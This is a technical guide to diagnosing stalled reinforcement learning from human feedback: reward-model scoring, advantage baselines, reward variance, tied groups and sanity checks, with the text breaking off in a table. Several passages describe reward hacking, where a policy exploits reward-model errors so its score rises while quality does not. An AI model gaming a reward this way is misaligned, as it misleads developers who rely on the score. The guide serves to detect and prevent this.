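# Checking a reward model when reinforcement learning stalls: obvious examples, score distributions and prompt effects

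## How does a reward model drive training, and what does a stalled run look like?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher for better responses. Developers use it to train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates responses, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that scored well. The language model being trained is called the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible response y for any prompt x. When the scores are based on human judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

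*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the classic procedure into three steps. A team first teaches a pretrained model to answer questions. The team then collects human preferences between answers and fits a reward model to them. Finally, the policy answers a set of prompts, the reward model grades the answers, and an algorithm uses the grades to adjust the policy. InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples for the question-answering step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

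As of 2026, a learned reward model is only one way to produce the reward. For mathematics and code, a short program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable by program wherever possible, because a program gives the same answer the same score every time and uses very little compute, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the policy can exploit. Every prompt in the training data for the language model Mellum 2 allowed an automatic check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for not using a reward model, whose noise might have swamped the training signal.

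Such checks mostly don't work for open-ended helpfulness, as *What Broke & Why* acknowledges, so the reward there comes from either a learned reward model or a general-purpose language model acting as judge. The judge often works from a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that it assesses one by one, and a formula then combines the verdicts into a single number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics depend strongly on the quality of the judge. Lambert writes that judges tend to score below purpose-built reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Some recipes combine several sources of reward. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, used automatic checks for reasoning problems and preference reward models for general requests. Learned scorers are therefore used mostly on tasks where no program can detect a wrong score, so they need checks of their own.

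### From preference pairs to a score

Most reward models are language models with an added layer that outputs a single number. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and its usual final layer gives a probability for each possible next token. To score a response, the reward model reads the prompt and response together, and the added layer's output at the last token is the score.

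The training data consist of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one of them marked as better. Write y⁺ for the better response, y⁻ for the worse, and r(x, y) for the score. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers y⁺:

P(y⁺ preferred) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimises the average, over all pairs, of

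loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, y⁺ names Canberra and y⁻ names Sydney. The reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.3. The margin, which is the better response's score minus the worse one's, is 1.2. The sigmoid σ turns that into a probability of 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. If the scores were swapped, the margin would be −1.2, the probability 0.23 and the loss 1.46. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Each training step pushes the margin up in proportion to one minus the probability, which is 0.77 for the wrongly ranked pair and 0.23 for the correctly ranked one. Most teams go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

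The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.3 would give the same loss, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary and can differ between prompts.

Developers usually summarise a finished reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the better response higher. They measure it on pairs kept out of training, where random guessing would give 50 per cent. Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so a pair the model gets right by 0.01 counts as much as one it gets right by 5.

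### From score to update

Reinforcement learning could simply raise the average score, but developers almost always add a brake. The standard objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from which training started, and β is a number the developer chooses. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from that starting model. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses the policy writes. If a response has a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −46 under the starting model, the difference is 6, and with β = 0.05 the penalty lowers its score by 0.3. The penalty keeps the policy near the competent model it started as and limits how far it can exploit errors in the reward model.

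Lambert derives the policy that solves this problem exactly. It is the starting model with every response reweighted:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

If two responses' scores differ by 0.1, the optimal policy with β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by e², or about 7.4. With β = 0.5 it multiplies them by only 1.2, which hardly anyone would notice in the output. The optimal policy depends only on the ratio of scores to β, so a reward model whose scores lie ten times closer together has the same effect on the optimum as a penalty ten times stronger. This makes compressed scores and a strong penalty easy to confuse when a run stalls.

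No one computes that optimum directly for a real language model. The algorithms approach it in small steps, and for each step they need the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than some baseline:

A(x, y) = r(x, y) − b(x)

A score of 1.5 is good if answers to that prompt usually score 0.5, but bad if they usually score 3. Each update therefore moves the policy's parameters in the direction that makes the response more probable, multiplied by the advantage, which is the score minus a baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero contributes nothing to the update. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average. The common algorithms differ mainly in how they get the baseline, which can be illustrated with four responses to one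 prompt that score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in early RLHF, trains a second large network, the value function, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward received minus this prediction, so the other three responses do not directly affect it. PPO also clips its updates, so a token stops contributing once its probability has moved past a set margin, commonly 20 per cent, in the desired direction.

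REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does not use a value function. It compares each response's score with the mean score of the other responses to the same prompt. If four responses score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the first has a baseline of 0.67 and an advantage of 1.33. The second has an advantage of zero, and the last two each have an advantage of −0.67.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, subtracts the mean score of the whole group from each response's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The same scores give advantages of 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Without the division, GRPO's advantages would equal those of RLOO up to a constant factor. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping. If all four responses had scored the same, their advantages would have been zero under both RLOO and GRPO.

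### What a stalled run looks like

A training run has stalled when the reward, or independently judged quality, stops rising well before it should. In reward hacking, the reward rises but independently judged quality does not. Flat quality fits both definitions, so telling the two cases apart requires comparing three curves: the mean reward of the policy's current responses, the policy's drift from the starting model, and the results of an evaluation not used in training, such as human ratings or a held-out benchmark.

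| Reward | Drift (KL) | Independent evaluation | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises, levels off late | Grows moderately | Rises with the reward | Healthy run near its end |
| Flat from early on | Near zero | Flat | Stall: the policy hardly moves |
| Flat or oscillating | Grows | Flat or falling | Stall: the policy moves without direction |
| Keeps rising | Keeps growing | Flat or falling | Reward hacking |

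Lambert reproduces a clear case of the last row, from an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022). They split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained the policy against only one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score no longer came with gains in the other's. A second reward model is an easy but imperfect substitute for an independent evaluation, because two models trained on the same annotators' preferences probably share some errors.

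Reward hacking also shows up in the model's responses. WalkingLabs' *Reinforcement Learning Training Debug Guide*, part of an open course, recommends tracking response length, repetition and stock formats alongside the reward, and reading the highest-scoring responses as soon as reward and evaluation results diverge.

A run can look stalled because of how it is measured. Training libraries often log more than one reward. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) explains that for PPO, the widely used library TRL records both the raw score and the score minus the drift penalty. If the penalty grows as fast as the raw score, the combined figure stays flat while the raw score is still climbing, so the raw score is the one to plot. Evaluations are also noisy. Lambert reports that in the Olmo 3 project, repeated runs of the same evaluation on the same model had a standard deviation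 of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval 3, a chat benchmark, and 0.22 on MMLU, a test of knowledge. A one-point change on the chat benchmark may therefore be noise.

### Causes outside the reward model

A flat reward curve can have causes other than the reward model. WalkingLabs advises finding the fault before changing any settings, checking the data and environment first, then the evaluation settings, then the reward, and finally the algorithm's internals. Five faults outside the reward model are common enough to rule out early, and each has a quick test.

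The reward may be connected to the training code incorrectly. Training can finish without an error message even if the reward's sign is reversed or the dataset's labels for preferred and rejected responses are swapped. Swapped labels are only partly a connection fault, because they corrupt the reward model during its own training. For classical reinforcement learning, WalkingLabs proposes scoring 100 episodes from a random policy and 100 from a crude hand-written expert, and not training until the expert scores clearly higher. The equivalent for a language model is to send a few good answers and a few garbled ones through the training code and check the advantages it computes. If the reward model ranks the answers correctly when called on its own but the training code does not, the fault lies between the two, for instance in how the code formats the conversation before scoring.

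Responses may be hitting the length limit. Developers cap response length to save computing time, and a policy that keeps hitting the cap produces texts that break off mid-sentence. These are unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and Lambert warns that their scores become unpredictable. Developers can check for this by counting the share of responses that end at the limit. Von Csefalvay treats more than 20 per cent as a problem, though his thresholds are a practitioner's rules of thumb, not based on a controlled study. Developers can raise the cap or, as Lambert recommends, score only the responses that finish and give the rest a penalty.

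The drift penalty may be too strong if the KL stays near zero for the whole run. A short run with β cut to, say, a tenth can test this. If drift and reward both start to climb, the penalty was too strong relative to the scores. Either β was too high, or β was sensible and the reward model's scores were very tightly packed, since the optimum depends only on the ratio of score to β. Printing the spread of the scores next to β takes a minute and helps distinguish the two cases.

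A learning rate that is too low makes the steps too small and produces much the same picture. Von Csefalvay suggests checking the clip fraction, the share of updates that PPO or GRPO clips, and regards less than 1 per cent as a hint that the steps are too small. However, the old and new policies are identical on the first step with each batch of responses, so a setup that takes only one step per batch clips nothing at any learning rate. Short runs at several learning rates are more reliable, and Lambert recommends about ten, spread over a wide range, for any new starting model. If the reward stays flat across the whole range, step size is probably not the cause.

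When a PPO run stalls, the value function may be fitting poorly. Its errors feed into the advantages and add noise to the policy's updates. WalkingLabs suggests testing this by fixing one batch of responses, freezing the policy, and training only the value function on that batch. If it still can't reproduce the rewards, it needs repair before anything else. The usual measure of fit is explained variance, and a score below zero means that always predicting the average would have been more accurate. A poor fit does not always rule out a fault in the reward model, however. InstructGPT initialized its value function from the reward model's weights, and in runs that do the same, a fault in the reward model may carry over to the value function.

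The reward model may be at fault when a run passes these tests but the reward still does not move, or when the reward rises but the independent evaluation does not improve. Three checks can then examine the reward model without another training run. Extreme pairs, in which any competent reader would agree that one response is much better, test whether the reward model scores that response higher. The distribution of scores, across the dataset and among several responses to one prompt, shows whether there are any differences for the policy to learn from. A prompt swap scores the same response under different prompts, which helps show how much of the score depends on the prompt and how much on the response.

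## When do the scores leave the policy with nothing to learn?

A policy learns from a prompt only if the responses it writes for that prompt get different scores. When they all score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, however well the reward model ranks other texts. A reward model can therefore do well on a benchmark of preference pairs and still stall a run. The benchmark responses usually come from other language models, and the policy may never write anything like them.

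### Why only differences count

Imagine a policy that chooses from a fixed list of responses to one prompt and has one adjustable number, θ(y), for each response. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(y′)), summed over all responses y′

The average reward is r̄ = Σ p(y) r(y). Its gradient, the direction in which training moves the numbers, has one component per response:

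∂r̄ / ∂θ(y) = p(y) · ( r(y) − r̄ )

A component of the gradient is large only if the policy writes the response often and the response's score is far from the average. The norm (length) of the whole gradient is the square root of Σ p(y)² (r(y) − r̄)². Since p(y) is at most 1, p(y)² is at most p(y), so the norm is at most the square root of Σ p(y) (r(y) − r̄)². This bound is the standard deviation of the reward among the policy's responses to this prompt, and its square is the within-prompt variance. Adding the same amount to every score for the prompt doesn't change the standard deviation or the variance.

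The table shows three cases with one good and one bad response. The ranking is perfect in all of them.

| Probability of the good response | Scores (good, bad) | Within-prompt variance | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0.0099 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.0001 | 0.007 |

In the top row, the scores are well separated, but the policy rarely writes the good response. In the bottom row, the policy writes it half the time, but the scores are nearly equal. Both cases produce a flat reward curve with almost no drift.

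A real run is worse off than the top row suggests, because it must estimate the gradient from samples. If the policy writes responses in groups of eight and each response has a 1 per cent chance of being good, 92 per cent of groups contain no good response.

Supervised fine-tuning does not share this weakness. It trains the model to reproduce a given good response, y, by following the gradient of log p(y). In the top row, this gradient has a norm of 1.4, a hundred times larger.

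### The same limit in language models

Language models build a response token by token, with a softmax at each step. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that a similar ceiling applies to them. For rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient of the expected reward V(x) for prompt x satisfies

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ(x) · SD(x)^(2/3)

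Here SD(x) is the within-prompt standard deviation, L is the response length, and γ(x) measures how much the network's outputs change when its parameters change. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the ceiling falls by a factor of 100. The average reward does not appear in the formula, so a prompt can leave plenty of room for improvement and still contribute almost nothing.

PPO's gradient has the same ceiling plus an extra term, which is zero at the start of each round and grows as the policy moves away from the version that generated the current responses. Optimisers such as Adam don't solve the problem either. They rescale the update for the whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes little compared with the others.

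The experiments used GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, with the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and a near-zero reward standard deviation. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the untrained model often continued the text instead of answering, so nearly all its responses earned the same low reward. Reinforcement learning changed the reward least on prompts that started with a small standard deviation (correlation 0.48 on NarrativeQA). Supervised fine-tuning showed almost no such pattern (0.05).

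Poor sampling could also explain these results, since a policy can't learn from good responses it never samples. Razin and colleagues therefore built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from samples. For some inputs, they first trained the model on a set of labels that excluded the one they would later reward. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning did so quickly.

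On NarrativeQA, the default setup reached an average training reward of 0.10, and the usual adjustments (higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for more varied output) all ended lower. A sweep over learning rates therefore can't repair a stall caused by low within-prompt variance. Adding a supervised phase before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.54. A shorter supervised phase, with 40 per cent of the usual steps and 1 per cent of the labelled inputs, led to 96 per cent of the reward reached after the full phase.

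### Accurate reward models that train slowly

The 2023 experiments did not use rewards learned from human feedback. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models and compared their pairwise accuracy with their within-prompt variance, which the paper calls reward variance. Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, drawn independently from the policy. Unlike accuracy, it depends on how far apart the scores are.

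Their main theorem concerns the time t that training needs to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a chosen amount:

t ≥ C · ( average within-prompt variance )^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts and uses the starting policy's responses. C depends on the size of the gain, the drift penalty, the maximum response length and the network's sensitivity to its parameters. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for both the reward model's score and true quality. The proof shows that the higher derivatives shrink along with the initial gradient, because otherwise a small gradient could grow quickly once training began. The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast training.

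A perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one, because accuracy does not determine the variance of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove this by constructing two reward models. One ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, and training with it can take arbitrarily long. The other scores one good response far above the rest but ranks nearly all the others incorrectly. Training with it quickly makes the good response more likely, at a speed that depends on that response's initial probability. These are extreme cases, but the full theorem covers almost any pair of accuracy levels.

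The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose A and B are both good responses, and one reward model gives a high score only to A while another gives a high score only to B. A policy that already writes A fairly often improves quickly under the first model but barely changes under the second, because it almost never writes B and all its other responses get the same score. The result reverses for a policy that favours B. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without considering the policy can't show this difference.

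The theory assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The comparisons between reward models also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every response, as in the softmax example. Real language models share parameters between responses, so only experiments can show whether the comparisons hold for them.

How much the spacing between scores matters also depends on how the reward model is used. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, without any training. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there, even if its scores differ by only a millionth.

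### What the experiments found

For the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference pairs. They used scores from ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward in place of human judgement. They also trained five reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many of the prompts had responses from the policy rather than the dataset. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but shrank its scores by a factor of 1,000 on half the prompts. All scores were on a common scale.

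| Reward model | Within-prompt variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

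The team then trained the policy with RLOO, using two responses per prompt, and ran each setup three times. The compressed model with the perfect ranking raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. This fits the table, where ArmoRM separates the policy's responses less than any of the five trained models.

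Higher variance gives a faster start, but accuracy matters more as training goes on. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could fall because of reward hacking. Accurate models also tended to reach a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy.

After one epoch, within-prompt variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the training reward and 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28 with the true reward, and an average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with it, at 0.94. These figures are imprecise because they come from only six reward models, one of them built to have unusually low variance. In three repeats with a 1-billion-parameter policy and other changes, the correlation between variance and the true reward fell to between 0.26 and 0.41, while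 the correlation with the training reward stayed higher, between 0.66 and 0.94. Within-prompt variance therefore predicts gains in the training reward better than it predicts gains in quality.

Another set of experiments used four public reward models with several starting policies. The reward model that raised true reward the most differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest benchmark score of the four, induced the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

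Multiplying every score by a constant c multiplies the variance by c², but it also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient, and in preliminary tests it did not change the trends. Scaling can still help when the drift penalty is limiting the policy's improvement, but lowering β would do the same. Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models towards larger margins or sampling more responses per prompt, but the best way to raise the variance remains an open question.

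### Groups in which every response scores the same

Automatic checkers usually give a response either full marks or none, and rubric judges may use only a few grades, so exact ties are common. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when every response in a group gets the same score, the group contributes only the drift penalty to the GRPO update, if the run has one.

For scores of 0 or 1, suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability that all G responses in a group score the same:

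p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |

The values for 90, 95 and 99 per cent mirror those for 10, 5 and 1 per cent, so the policy learns as little from very easy prompts as from very hard ones. With groups of eight, most groups give no learning signal once the success rate drops below about 8 per cent. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a benefit, because training automatically concentrates on prompts at the edge of the policy's ability. However, the prompts that give no signal still use computing time.

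*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of GRPO groups had no gradient at the worst point of training. The policies in that work had too much supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. A short supervised phase can correct low variance but may cause it if extended too far.

Ties also become more common as a run succeeds. *DAPO* (2025), a report by ByteDance and university researchers on training a 32-billion-parameter model for mathematics, found that the share of prompts with only correct responses kept rising, so fewer prompts in each batch contributed and the updates became noisier. The team's remedy, dynamic sampling, draws extra prompts and discards those whose responses are all right or all wrong until the batch is full. Adding it raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. It was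 the last of several changes added in turn, so the eight-point gain may depend partly on the earlier ones.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, used groups of eight and found that dynamic sampling held back further improvement after about step 75 and used more compute. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only poor ones to compare. But the rule in *DAPO* keeps or drops a prompt's responses together, so the two experiments may not have tested quite the same method.

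Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested whether discarding groups whose responses all receive the same score explains GRPO's success. They started from plain Reinforce, which uses the raw score, here +1 or −1, without a baseline. Under that method, an all-wrong group still changes the policy, making every response in it less likely without pointing to a better one. Removing all-wrong groups produced the largest improvement, while removing all-correct groups did little. With both removed, the method averaged 56.4 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 56.3 for GRPO and 53.9 for plain Reinforce.

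Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO works well mainly because it discards groups in which every answer is wrong. Subtracting the group mean also sets the advantages in these groups to zero, yet in their own experiments a variant with only this change did not improve reward and drifted further from the starting model. All-wrong groups clearly harm a method without a baseline, but removing them probably doesn't fully explain GRPO's results.

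Dynamic sampling generates responses before discarding them, and later methods try to avoid this waste. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes GRESO, which uses past rewards to predict which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. *LEEPS* (2026) selects prompts likely to produce both right and wrong answers, without generating extra responses to choose them. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases the advantage of the rare correct responses to hard prompts.

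Some methods get an update from the tied groups themselves. RL-ZVP, also described in *EP-GRPO*, computes non-zero advantages from the policy's uncertainty at each token. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a diversity reward, so responses that tie on correctness can still differ in total score. In a tied group, though, the whole update comes from the diversity reward, which can keep the policy exploring but gives no information about which response is better.

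Learned reward models rarely produce exact ties, because their scores are continuous. A filter that removes only groups with zero variance would keep a group with scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it can turn these tiny gaps into advantages as large as those from much wider gaps. Developers therefore need to know whether the score differences are large enough to be meaningful.

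### Measuring the variance on the policy's own responses

The measurement needs no training run. Razin and colleagues drew 500 training prompts, sampled 10 responses to each from the starting policy and scored all 5,000. For a stalled run, the responses should come from the current policy, with the same temperature and length limit as in training, because the variance changes as the policy does. For k responses to one prompt with mean score m, the estimate is

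s² = Σ (score − m)² / (k − 1)

With ten responses, the estimate for a single prompt is typically off by almost half its value if the scores are roughly normal. The average over 500 prompts is accurate to a few per cent. Single prompts are even harder to judge when good responses are rare. If only 1 per cent of responses are good, about nine in ten prompts will have none among their ten responses. The average shows whether the run as a whole has a signal, but identifying the prompts that lack one takes more responses per prompt.

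Reward models score on different scales, so their standard deviations must be normalized before they can be compared. Razin and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of all 5,000 scores. After this division, the average within-prompt variance is roughly the share of total score variance that lies among responses to the same prompt. ArmoRM's value was 0.256, so about three quarters of its variance lay between prompts. A low value can therefore mean that the scores within each prompt are close together or that the averages of different prompts are far apart. One can also divide by the typical margin on pairs of clearly good and clearly bad responses, which large differences between prompts do not distort.

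The share of prompts with any variance in their scores is also useful when many scores are exactly tied. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines this measure, and a training script can log it at every step.

Developers can estimate how much of the variance is noise by comparing two scores for each response. A language model acting as judge may score the same response differently each time, so developers can score the same text twice. A reward model usually returns almost the same score for identical text, so they can instead rescore each response after an edit that leaves its quality unchanged, such as an extra line break. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the noise variance. If the within-prompt standard deviation is 0.30 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the variances are 0.09 and 0.0625. Only the remaining 0.0275, or about 31 per cent of the observed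 variance, can reflect real differences between responses.

Late in a successful run, score variance can be low because most responses are good, so it is a problem only if independently judged quality still has room to rise. In that case, developers can read a few groups of responses with nearly equal scores. If the responses are almost identical, the policy has stopped exploring, and a new reward model would not help much. If they clearly differ in quality, the reward model is failing to distinguish them. If they are all poor in much the same way, developers can score good responses to the same prompts from a stronger model. If those score much higher, the reward model can recognise good work that the policy does not yet produce, and a short phase of supervised training may help the policy improve again.

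## Does the reward model rank obviously good responses above obviously bad ones?

A wide spread of scores helps a policy learn only if better responses get higher scores. The quickest way to check this is to score pairs of responses in which one is plainly better than the other.

Held-out preference pairs also measure ranking, but their labels are often debatable. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained small reward models on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated responses. The response marked as better had a higher helpfulness rating than the other in 5,494 pairs, an equal rating in 1,052 and a lower one in 121. A reward model with 75 per cent accuracy on such data could be mediocre or close to the best the labels allow. When one response is obviously good and the other obviously bad, accuracy should be close to 100 per cent, and every miss needs an explanation.

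### Building and scoring the pairs

Developers start by drawing 50 to 200 prompts at random from the set the policy trains on. A person or a strong language model writes one good response to each prompt. Someone should read all of these responses, because if one is wrong, the reward model may correctly give it a low score and appear faulty. A script or a language model then makes several flawed versions of each response.

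| Flawed version | How to make it | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Leave only the marker that ends a response | The code mishandles short inputs, or the response hardly affects the score |
| Truncated | Cut the sound response halfway, in mid-sentence | Completeness does not affect the score |
| Shuffled | Put its words or sentences in random order | The score depends on vocabulary, not sense |
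| Off-topic | Use a sound response to another prompt, of similar length | The score reflects polish, not relevance |
| Copy of the prompt | Repeat the prompt as the answer | Overlap with the prompt raises the score |
| Factually reversed | Swap the names, turn yes into no, change the result | The model lacks the knowledge, or style outweighs content |
| Needless refusal | Politely decline a harmless request | Training data rewarded refusals too broadly |

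A scorer that only counted words would correctly rank empty, truncated and refusing responses below a good one, because they are usually much shorter. It would tie on a shuffled version of the good response and do no better than chance on an off-topic response of similar length, so including both in the test helps catch it. Developers can make the test stricter by padding a false answer until it is twice as long as the true one.

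Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so this test can't show how much the prompt alone adds to the score.

Both responses should go through the function that the training loop calls, with the same conversation format, length limit, batch size and score rescaling. The recorded score should be the one used in the advantage calculation. If each of 100 prompts has one sound response and seven flawed versions of it, there are 800 texts, which a typical reward model can score in minutes.

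Developers should report accuracy and the median margin separately for each kind of flaw, counting ties as failures. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly for six kinds and none for the seventh still has a pooled accuracy of 86 per cent. The margin is easiest to interpret next to the standard deviation of scores for the policy's own responses to a single prompt. Suppose the sound response scores 0.4 higher than the shuffled one, and the policy's drafts for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.3. The margin is then barely larger than the typical gap between two drafts, so much of the variation among the drafts' scores probably reflects something other than quality.

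### How many pairs, and how to read the result

If a fraction p of all pairs of one kind would fail, n random pairs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from ln 20, which is 2.996.

| Pairs | Upper bound on failure rate if all pass | Accuracy range expected from guessing |
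|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 36–64% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 40–60% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 43–57% |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Seven flawed responses to each of 50 prompts do not give 350 independent pairs, because the seven pairs for each prompt share that prompt and its sound response, so the bound applies to each kind of flaw separately, with n equal to the number of prompts. A test can still miss rare problems. If 1 per cent of prompts cause a failure, a test of 100 prompts has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them.

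Accuracy near 50 per cent on every kind of flaw means that the score can't be used to judge quality. If the margins are also near zero, the code may be reading almost the same output for every text. If the margins are large but randomly positive or negative, the score depends on something unrelated to quality. A scoring layer with random weights can make accuracy vary widely between kinds of flaw, so it might be 90 per cent on one and 15 per cent on another. Such a layer scores each text consistently, but the scores are meaningless. Some libraries create one, with only a warning, when the saved model lacks a scoring layer.

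If accuracy is near zero on every kind of example, the reward model separates good responses from bad ones but ranks them in reverse, because either a sign is reversed or the training labels were swapped. Comparing the model's raw output with the reward used in training shows which is the cause.

Accuracy slightly below 50 per cent can mean that a model measures the wrong quality for the pairs being tested. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, by the developers of a widely used reward-model benchmark, includes a model that scored the preferred response higher in only 45 to 46 per cent of 985 ordinary pairs. Guessing would rarely give less than 47 per cent on that many pairs. The model estimates cost, meaning harm, so a higher score means a worse response. But harm is not simply the opposite of helpfulness, and reversing the sign of the scores would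 raise accuracy to only about 55 per cent.

If the reward model fails on only one kind of flaw, the cause is usually a gap in its training data, since a general coding fault would affect the other kinds too. Developers can add preference pairs with that flaw, retrain the model, and test it on new prompts. For empty responses, a rule that assigns a fixed low reward takes less work than retraining and is more reliable. A model that fails on reversed facts may not have learned those facts, and giving it a reference answer can help more than adding preference data.

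Noisy labels can produce perfect accuracy with small margins. Suppose a data processing error swaps 10 per cent of the labels at random. For a pair on which people would otherwise always agree, the Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the model gives the better response a 0.9 probability of being preferred, which corresponds to a margin of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. The margin that minimises the loss falls to 0.85 with 30 per cent of labels swapped, and to zero with half of them swapped. The model can still rank the pair correctly as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped, but the margin shrinks well before that point.

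### Faults in the code around the model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes the best-known case of a reversed reward, which a code change at OpenAI caused. The same change flipped the sign of the drift penalty, so the policy's text stayed fluent instead of collapsing into gibberish. The policy learned to write sexually explicit text because the instructions told annotators to rate such text very low. The team noticed only after the run had finished. Scoring a few pairs of obviously good and bad responses with the training code would probably have exposed the error before the run began.

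Several other faults involve where the code reads the score. It should read the score at the last token, which for most models is an end-of-response marker. Training shaped the output only at that position, so the output anywhere else is unpredictable.

To measure the effect of a missing end marker, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response in HelpSteer2's validation set under its own prompt and under four unrelated ones, with and without the marker. The table gives the average drop in score under an unrelated prompt, in standard deviations of the original scores.

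| Reward model | With end marker | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 0.51 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 2.22 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.64 | 0.68 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.09 | 0.52 |

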